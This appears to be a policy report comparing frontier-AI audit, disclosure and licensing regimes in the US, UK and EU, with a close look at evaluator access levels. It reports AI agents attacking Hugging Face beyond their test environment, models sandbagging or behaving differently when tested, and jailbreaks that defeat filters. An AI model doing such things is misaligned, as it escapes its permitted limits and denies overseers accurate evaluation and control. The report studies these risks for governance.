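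The law gives nobody the power to suspend a model. Its closest equivalent to a licence is a disclosure statement. From January 2027, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois only if it has filed a statement and paid a fee, and it must renew the statement every year. But the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and the law does not require the agency to judge whether the model is safe. Operating without a current statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

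The audit can still change how companies behave. A published finding that a developer ignored its own rules would embarrass the developer, give the attorney general evidence and help injured people who sue under other laws. This is better than relying on the company's word. But the audit works best on companies that care about their reputation, and these may be the most likely to follow their own rules without one.

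### Disclosure under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and was the model for much of the Illinois law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that large developers must publish a safety framework covering how they govern, reduce and secure against catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Before deploying a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. They can redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

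SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider took part. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law will be hard to enforce except in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the expert report that SB 53 drew on: "Transparency alone is insufficient". That report used the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can distort public understanding.

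In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's approach. They argue that governments know too little about frontier AI to write good detailed rules, but that serious harm may occur while they wait for better evidence. SB 53 relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their safeguards and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Several people who worked on the report have since taken jobs with the parties involved, including California's emergency services office, Anthropic and OpenAI.

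SB 53 was probably a sensible first step, because a legislature that knew little about these models could easily have required the wrong tests. But officials can check a company's account only if they have something to compare it with. Whistleblowers and incident reports can reveal a false statement, but they are less likely to reveal an honest mistake, such as a test that missed a dangerous ability, because nobody inside the company knows about it.

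Much therefore depends on how California applies the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list unresolved choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. Requiring specific frameworks would help most, because precise promises are easier to verify in California and to audit in Illinois. The Carnegie report also says California needs stronger evaluators and better information on serious incidents, and must prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

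New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definitions and thresholds in Illinois closely follow those in California and the amended New York law. The deadline for reporting a critical incident is 15 days in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In each state, only the attorney general enforces the law. Advocates had pushed for an annual outside audit, but neither California nor New York requires one, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms.

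### California's voluntary verifiers and audit registry

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a category of approved "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving these organisations by January 2028, including technical expertise, sound methods and independence from the companies they assess (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending an approval, for instance after a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or a cybersecurity lapse. It will consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety.

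California's law gives the reviewer something close to conditional permission. A verification organisation must report every year on its methods and funding, and it can lose its status if it does poor work. But the law expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier to develop or deploy an AI system, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls the framework voluntary.

Under an earlier version of SB 813, private bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificates of models that no longer met their requirements (drafting history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies would have had a strong reason to take part, because a court hearing an injury lawsuit would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

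A developer that let its safeguards weaken could then have lost valuable legal protection without any regulator switching off its model. But a victim would have had to overcome the presumption, often without access to the company's records. A certifier that depended on developers' fees might also have been reluctant to withdraw a certificate. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but does not settle the case. This is fairer to victims, but it gives a developer much less reason to pay for an audit.

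AB 1405 deals with auditors more broadly. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law without first registering. An auditor may not:

- audit a company if it has a financial or other interest that would impair its independence;
- check work that it designed or operated for that company;
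- assign somebody who had an important role in the audited work at that company during the previous 12 months.

Auditors also may not negotiate for a job at a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final version allows it. An auditor who hopes to be hired after the audit still has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions the job until the audit is over.

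The most valuable rule in AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe the limits of the audit in the report, including anything within its scope that nobody assessed and any important gaps in evidence or access. This would make it harder for a company to present a brief look at selected documents as proof that its model is safe. However, the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

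Registered auditors have to describe their methods and the basis for their claims of accuracy, and members of the public can report misconduct, but registration is not proof of skill or a state endorsement. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove them after giving them notice and a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from several of these requirements, which may draw large accounting firms into the market whether or not they know much about frontier models.

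Illinois needs qualified auditors from January 2028. That is also California's deadline for publishing its criteria for verification organisations, and the Californian register may not open until a year later. The first Illinois audits will therefore happen before anyone can tell from either Californian system which auditors are good. After that, Illinois developers could voluntarily use auditors that California has approved.

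### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. They should also prevent models from gaining unintended access to other systems.
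2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls and monitoring work properly.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The Accord is voluntary. It says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", and President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Unlike Executive Order 14409, the Accord doesn't involve the government in testing models before release.

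Its scope is still wider than that of many legal duties. The controls are meant to operate during training as well as deployment, and they address the risk of a model breaking out of its permitted environment. An audit of those controls could have been useful before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because auditors would have examined how the company contained its models as well as what it released.

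CNA reports that government officials and the companies set dates for these steps on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

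Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards. That could work if the auditor helps the company see what it needs to measure. But an auditor who helps design the controls may later have to judge its own advice, which AB 1405 forbids for the audits it covers. It would be cleaner to let the auditor comment on the standards while the company and outside experts write them.

The published dates cover only when the audits start, not how often they will take place. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the findings at least reach people who can overrule the chief executive. A board that takes them seriously could delay a dangerous release faster than any state attorney general could. But directors also have a duty to the company's owners, and may find it hard to accept a delay that only their company faces.

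The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could ease this problem if they all accept the same limits. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A public authority could reduce this legal risk by setting the standards, and would probably make them stricter.

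### The same failure under each set of rules

Suppose the developer of Sieve, the fictional model that finds software flaws, is large enough for all these rules to apply and has signed the Accord. It released a public version in February 2028 and passed its first Illinois audit in March. In April somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats the filter. Strangers can now use Sieve to search for flaws in hospital software, though nobody has been hurt yet.

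In the EU, the jailbreak undermines the developer's reasons for releasing Sieve. If the developer follows the Code, it must reassess the risk and update its Model Report within a reasonable time. The Commission can examine Sieve and, if the concern is serious enough, require the developer to restrict it. None of these steps is automatic, and the public version may stay online while officials investigate.

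In Illinois, the jailbreak probably isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody has been injured and Sieve hasn't deceived its developer. The next audit may be almost a year away. The auditor will then check whether the company responded as it promised in its framework. If the company promised to suspend a model with a broken filter and didn't, the attorney general can seek a fine. If it made no such promise, it may not have violated SB 315.

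California and New York could also argue that the developer had broken a promise, but without an audit their officials would find the breach harder to discover. A Californian verification organisation would examine the failure only if the developer had hired one. Under the Accord, the external auditor could report the faulty filter to the board committee, which would decide with the other directors and managers whether to take Sieve offline.

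| Scheme | Trigger | Reviewer | Interval | What the public sees | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | AI Office; outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Before release, after major changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Summaries where they help to reduce risk | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
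| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Auditor that the developer chooses and pays | Every year from 2028 | Summary and redacted audit report | None; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds as Illinois for the full duties | No outside reviewer required; state officials receive reports | Developer reports with each new model | Framework and model reports, with redactions | None; fines |
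| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Hiring a verifier or auditor | Approved verification organisation or registered auditor | None for developers | Details of registered auditors; no duty to publish audits | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | No annual outside audit | Developer reports with each new model | Framework and model reports, with redactions | None; fines |
| White House Accord | Voluntary signature | External auditor and board committee | Starting dates only | Announcement of the control process | Only the company itself |

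## Proposals for mandatory licences for the most capable models

Under the EU and American rules, a developer may release a model unless somebody acts to stop it. Under a mandatory licence, the developer would have to wait for approval, even if the regulator was slow or short of staff. The protection this gives and its drawbacks depend on the stage at which a developer needs the licence and what it has to prove. A campaign group, a think tank and a parliamentary committee have proposed very different schemes.

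### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has the broadest plan. The American edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent federal agency that would issue three kinds of licence:

- **Training licence.** A developer needs one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU. It must submit a detailed plan for managing the risks of development and deployment, including how it would shut the system down.
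- **Compute licence.** Cloud providers and data centres need one if they can run more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They must keep track of their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- **Application licence.** A company that builds a product on a licensed model must declare its purpose and the sector it is for. Approval is automatic if the product closely resembles a licensed one and adds no significant capability.

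The compute licence helps enforce the training licence, because a developer that trains in secret still needs a data centre. One centre at the compute threshold would take over three years to carry out 10²⁵ operations. But ten centres just below the threshold could together do it in about four months if the developer could link them efficiently, so the agency would also have to look for groups of unlicensed centres.

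*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a system of separate licences in which, for example, Microsoft would hold one for its data centres, and OpenAI would hold one to train a model and another to deploy it. It also describes a single licence that a developer obtains before development begins and keeps only by meeting further requirements at each later stage. The single licence is closer to conditional permission and gives the regulator more leverage, because a developer that neglected its safeguards after release could lose the right to train its next model.

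ControlAI also proposes four prohibitions that would apply even to models below the computing thresholds. The first three would prohibit AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments, or improving other AI systems. The fourth would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system without a robust safety case for its capabilities of concern, which makes it a condition for permission rather than a ban.

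The other prohibitions are broad. Read literally, the rule against AI systems improving other AI systems would stop a developer from using a coding model to help write the software for its next model. The rule on escape covers access to outside systems even when their owners have authorised it, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe. The regulator would therefore decide whether OpenAI could keep letting its Daybreak Red customers do attack testing.

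A commission would run the agency. The president would nominate its members for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Industry fees could fund the agency. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application. But ControlAI specifies no term for licences and no procedure for revoking them, so a licence could last indefinitely, like a Californian permit to deploy driverless cars.

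### Third Way's vetting before release

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centre-left American think tank Third Way, proposes that every new frontier model must pass an independent evaluation before its public release in the United States. Models would count as frontier based on their amount of training and their capabilities. The evaluators would decide whether a model was safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market.

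Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access before the public. Decisions to release or block a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, though he doesn't suggest how long they should last. Evaluators would keep working with the developer during training and after release. But the only binding decision he describes comes just before release, which would have been too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during an internal test.

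He offers two choices for the evaluator. One is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, which would have the simpler legal position and easier access to classified information. But government agencies can be slow, and the White House could interfere in its decisions.

The other choice is for the government to license private verification organisations, much as California plans to approve its voluntary verifiers. Private verifiers might work faster and be harder for politicians to control. But the developers would pay them, so they might approve whatever their customers wanted to sell.

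*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives another reason to use private verifiers: the necessary tests don't exist yet. Several competing companies might well develop them faster than one small federal office. But the companies would also have a reason to make the tests easy, so the government would at least have to approve them.

Two proposals by US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan use such verifiers. In the draft that the Washington Examiner describes, verifiers report to CAISI at least twice a year, and a state or federal attorney general can ask a court to block a model that a verifier considers too dangerous. Under their later FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

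Sexton points out that neither text requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. A verifier with serious doubts but no evidence of an imminent catastrophe might file its report while the model went on sale. The bills would therefore create recurring review and a power to halt a model in an emergency, but not a licence.

Both of Sexton's choices depend on a stronger CAISI. He puts its budget at $15 million a year and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the budget at about $10 million. An increase to $100 million would multiply the budget roughly seven to ten times and give CAISI more money than Britain's AISI has now. Hiring the testers would probably take longer than approving the money.

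### The House of Commons committee's power to stop

AISI is well funded by comparison, but no British law makes developers cooperate with it. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI access to new models before release. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

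The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce it. The proposals would change four things:

- **Access.** Public testers would have a legal right to examine models, instead of relying on the developer's consent.
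- **Evidence before release.** Developers of high-risk systems would have to produce a safety assessment for independent scrutiny before deployment.
- **Internal use.** Safeguards would apply to training, testing and use inside the company, and the regulator could pause high-risk training or tests.
- **Power to stop.** The regulator could delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company could not control.

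Developers would also have to report near misses, which the Illinois law mostly leaves out.

These are powers to intervene, so a developer could apparently go ahead after submitting its evidence unless the regulator objected. As in the EU, a model could then go on sale before an overworked regulator had read the report. A compulsory waiting period between assessment and release would largely solve this.

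The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The British edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would instead make AISI the regulator. People who understand the tests would then make the decision, but developers might be less frank with testers who could shut down their models.

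| Question | ControlAI | Third Way | Commons committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule control? | Large training runs, large data centres and applications | Public release of frontier models | High-risk training, testing and deployment |
| At which stage? | Before training, while data centres operate, and before each new application | Before release, with later checks | Throughout development and use |
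| On what evidence? | Risk plans, customer checks and declared purposes | Independent evaluation of the model | Safety assessment with independent scrutiny |
| Who decides? | New commission and board of experts | CAISI, or licensed verifiers with the Commerce Department | New regulator, within limits that ministers set |
| For how long? | No term given | For a limited time, length not given | Until the regulator intervenes |
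| How does permission end? | Shutdown order | Failed review or emergency order | Pause, prohibition or suspension |

A licence should probably last no more than six months, the usual interval between reports on the most capable models under the EU's Code of Practice. After that, the evidence for granting it may be out of date, because developers and users may have greatly changed the model.

### Checkpoints during training

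A licence to train has to rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities, and *Certified Safe* makes that forecast part of the permission. Before training, the developer estimates how the capabilities will grow. Tests at checkpoints then show whether they are growing as expected and whether the developer can still manage them.

Suppose the developer of Sieve, the fictional model that finds software flaws, predicts that Sieve will find 20% of the flaws in a set of test programs halfway through training and 50% at the end. At the halfway checkpoint, Sieve finds 45%. Training should stop even though this is below the final figure that the regulator accepted, because the developer has misjudged its own model and the safeguards may be too weak for the capabilities that Sieve would gain from further training.

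The regulator and the developer negotiate release requirements during training, and each requirement comes with an experiment to test it. Before it finishes the model, the developer therefore knows what it will have to prove, unlike the American developers who faced the improvised reviews of June 2026.

Checkpoints also give auditors something definite to check. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can tell from a company's records whether training stopped at the agreed point and whether the test result was within the forecast, but a company that follows every step can still produce a dangerous model.

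### Open weights and irreversible release

All three proposals rely on someone being able to stop a model after release. A suspension has little effect once the developer has published the weights. The regulator can order the developer to take down the download page, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them.

The other safeguards fail too. Identity checks, classifiers and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so anyone running their own copy can leave them out. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them with further training, which usually costs far less than training the original model. The developer can't see what people do with the copies, so it also loses the evidence a regulator would use to detect that something had gone wrong.

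All the evidence for an open release must come beforehand, and reviewers have to test the most dangerous version that somebody could make from the weights. They need to remove the model's refusals, train it further on dangerous material, connect it to good tools and give it plenty of computing power. Tests of the developer's filters are irrelevant because an attacker won't use those filters.

Reviewers also have to allow for better techniques discovered later. The one-year margin in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched is too short for open weights, because a new case a year later can't undo the release. The margin has to cover the whole time the copies remain useful.

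A rough calculation shows how much stricter review has to be when a model's weights are public. Suppose reviewers have a 2% chance of missing a fault that causes $10 million of harm each month the model is in use. If the developer hosts the model and suspends it after two months, the expected harm is $400,000 (0.02 × 2 × $10 million). If the weights are public and people use them for three years, the expected harm is $7.2 million, 18 times as much. To bring it back to $400,000, the reviewers would have to reduce their chance of missing the fault from 2% to about 0.1%.

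The harm might change over three years. Defenders can repair many of the flaws a hacking model finds, so the danger from old copies should fall. They may have no similar way to reduce the danger from a model that helps people make biological weapons.

A regulator could require a developer to host a model for six months before publishing its weights. Vetted defenders could use this time to fix their software, and the developer could learn from real use while still able to withdraw the model. But this use would mostly show how the model behaves with its filters on, so reviewers would still need to test it without them.

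For some models, no realistic evidence would be enough to justify publishing the weights. With its cyber safeguards off, Astra broke into a simulated network that AISI had designed to be very hard to attack. A regulator could reasonably grant OpenAI a conditional licence to offer Astra through its own servers, where filters and monitoring apply, but forbid it to publish the weights.

Such a ban has drawbacks, because researchers can study an open-weight model without asking the developer, and users can keep running it if a government cuts off a hosted service, as happened with Fable 5. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) recommends that companies relying on a single US provider for critical work make contingency plans. An open-weight model is an obvious backup.

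Developers can also argue that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already available to download. This is a good argument when such a model exists, but it makes the first open release at each level of danger especially important, because every later developer can point to it. Reviewers should therefore be strictest with a model that would be the first to make a hazardous capability freely available, and should check any claim that an existing model is just as capable.

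Theft can make a model's weights public without the developer's consent. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government can steal weights from American AI companies. A licence that starts at release comes too late to prevent such theft, which is a strong reason to require good security before training begins.

### Developers outside the licensor's reach

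The Commons committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers are releasing more of theirs with open weights. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that traditional regulation is much weaker when applied to development at the global frontier.

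Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and weaker models and algorithms to steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies are behind and depend on American work. The more they discover for themselves, the less an American slowdown would hold them back.

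Countries can also require safety tests for access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to do this jointly with members of the EU. A company that wants to sell to all of them would have a strong reason to accept testing before release. But the requirement wouldn't affect companies that don't want to sell there, so a criminal in São Paulo could still download an untested Chinese model.

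A national licence can delay the spread of a hazardous capability, but probably can't prevent it permanently. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to prepare. A licence can give them a lot of time if the country's own companies are well ahead. If a foreign model with similar abilities is already public, a licence mainly reduces the chance of something worse.

### Too much power for one licensor

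A government that can stop a dangerous model might also stop one that gives answers it dislikes. According to Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, broad shutdown powers let officials react quickly to an emergency but also make it easier to censor a company. One sign of this risk is a White House official's statement, reported in Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, that the government will probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate".

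Sexton replies that the government already has a veto in practice, so a law could make its use more predictable. This is a good answer if the law has precise criteria. A broad, vague licensing law could make things worse, because a refusal under it would be much harder for a company to overturn than an improvised order with a doubtful legal basis.

ControlAI's commission would divide the power between two parties and stagger its members' terms. Staggered terms give little protection if a president can dismiss any member who disagrees, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent commissions while their lawsuits continued.

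The Cato Institute wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. In an emergency this could take too long, but the EU's rules on facial recognition suggest a compromise. The regulator could suspend a model at once, but would have to apply to a court within 24 hours and lift the suspension if the court refused. This should be practical because suspensions of frontier models would be rare.

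### Free speech

In the United States, a company could also challenge a licence requirement under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts presume that "prior restraints", which are government bans on speech before it is published, are unconstitutional. In the classic cases, the government had to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

The Cato Institute argues that the First Amendment protects much of what people do with AI models, because they use them to write, do research and run political campaigns. The strength of this argument depends on what the licence covers. A company training a model privately hasn't published anything, and a rule about the security of its data centre looks much like other industrial safety rules. Suspending a hosted model interferes more with speech, because it stops millions of people from using the model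 for lawful expression.

Free-speech objections are strongest against a licence to publish weights, and review before release matters most for published weights. In 1999 a US federal appeals court ruled that the export licensing rules for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint, though it later withdrew the opinion. It is unclear whether courts would treat weights the same way, since weights are billions of numbers that people run on a computer but don't read.

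Requiring a safety case conflicts with the law on prior restraints, because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer and the law puts it on the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system partly because the censor did not have to go to court promptly and prove its case. A careful law might leave the burden on developers for training and hosted services, but require the government to prove the danger quickly if it wants to block the publication of weights.

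A narrow definition of the danger would help as well. The Cato Institute wants the threshold for government action to be as clear as possible, and points to a draft law that Anthropic has shown to legislators. The draft uses the same casualty and dollar figures as the Illinois law. These figures are clear after a disaster, but officials still have to predict beforehand whether a model could contribute to one. The law would therefore also need to specify which test results count as sufficient evidence.

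### Advantages for the largest companies

Licences can protect established companies from competition. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that rich developers can afford independent tests much more easily than small developers can. If a review costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, and a company with $50 million spends 20%. Delays could hurt new companies even more, since established companies can keep selling their existing models while they wait.

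Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative website, accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that would benefit itself. In late November, Amodei proposed letting the government block the release and internal use of a model with unacceptable risks, through a defined administrative process. Hot Air claims that people with ties to Anthropic would become the auditors. A company's financial interest doesn't make its proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for others to choose the auditors and write the thresholds.

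The same concern applies to an industry regulator. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed one modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry oversees stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new government agency that would promote competition as well as enforce safety testing.

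Exempting small companies is a poor solution. Illinois does not require audits of developers with little revenue, but a start-up's model can be as dangerous as Anthropic's. It would be better to base the rule on the model's capabilities and have the government pay for small developers' tests. The licence fees that ControlAI proposes could cover that cost if large companies paid more.

### No agreed standard of "safe enough"

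Smith wrote in early 2024 that the science of testing AI models was in its infancy. The tests have improved since then, but the Commons committee still found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance. Without an agreed standard, a licensor might refuse every model out of caution or approve the models whose developers defended them most skilfully.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common hazard scale to replace the separate thresholds that companies set. American science, security and health agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards required at each level. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. The scale is modelled on biosafety levels, which require stronger containment in laboratories that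 handle more dangerous germs.

Under this approach, the regulator has to establish how dangerous a model is and whether the required safeguards work, rather than declare the model safe. That seems feasible for hacking, where reviewers can measure which systems a model can break into. It is much harder for loss of control. A laboratory knows which germs it stores, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

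Science can't determine how much risk to accept. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations also make that choice, and the Commons committee is right to give it to ministers. The lack of a perfect standard is a good reason to start with capabilities that testers can already measure and to issue licences for short periods, but a much weaker reason to leave the decision to each company.

### Bills in Congress and Parliament

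Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. De Mooy describes an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. In July the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation within weeks, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described mandatory testing before release as one of several ideas under discussion.

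Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Wiblin reports that Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. If every Democratic senator supported a bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote.

President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protections and "kill switches" might attract such majorities. He expects a strong standalone law to be much harder to pass.

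In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single statutory body on 14 September. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the committee's finding that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. The new body would have the power to do this testing and to withdraw risky systems, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

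Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several bills from individual members of Parliament. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage AI risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes mostly international or voluntary measures. He has asked companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with testing, and set up a cabinet committee on AI. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027.

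## Access, independence and timing of outside review

Every licensing proposal assumes that a reviewer will notice when a model is too dangerous or a safeguard has stopped working. Even a competent reviewer can miss this if the company shows them too little, if they need the company's goodwill for their next project, or if the model behaves better in tests than in real use. They may also find the problem too late to prevent harm.

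### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the levels before it.

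| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | What a reviewer can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions; read answers and written reasoning; try unfinished versions and one without refusals; switch classifiers on and off | Hazardous topics in the training data, the model's tools, how well its filters perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of what the model can do |
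| AL2 | Train the model further on the reviewer's own data; see the probability of each possible word; see the classifiers' verdicts | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in operation | At least 20 business days | Abilities that refusals hide, rare behaviour, specific gaps in the filters |
| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations; test the classifiers separately | Full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour that questions alone don't bring out |

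Suppose the fictional model Sieve scores badly on a hacking test. With AL1 access, the reviewer can read its reasoning and try the version without refusals, which will often show whether Sieve refused the task or couldn't do it. But Sieve might underperform on purpose (sandbagging) without revealing this in its written reasoning. With AL2 access, the reviewer can train Sieve briefly on examples of software flaws. If the score jumps, Sieve probably had most of the ability already. With AL3 access, the reviewer can also search Sieve's internal calculations for signs of sandbagging.

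AL2 also makes rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a certain one-word answer, a reviewer who can see the model's probabilities can read that figure after one try, while a reviewer who sees only the answers needs about 10,000 tries to see it once.

Deeper access creates security risks. An evaluator with AL3 access could learn enough to copy parts of the model, and anyone who hacked the evaluator might learn how to get past the model's filters. Hacking is a realistic worry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in 2026. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by having evaluators work through the company's own servers or on its premises. They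 consider AL2 access clearly feasible for frontier companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried the deepest AL3 methods on a closed model.

Evaluators have usually had much less than 20 business days. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had a week or less, and Britain's AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access takes longer to use, so granting it for only a few days limits its value.

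Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Under conditional permission the decision always depends on the result, so AL3 should probably be the norm for a first approval. AL1 could be enough for a renewal if the model has barely changed.

### What METR learned from OpenAI's logs

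The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why reviewers also need a company's records. Hundreds of AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them in ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how this happened. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

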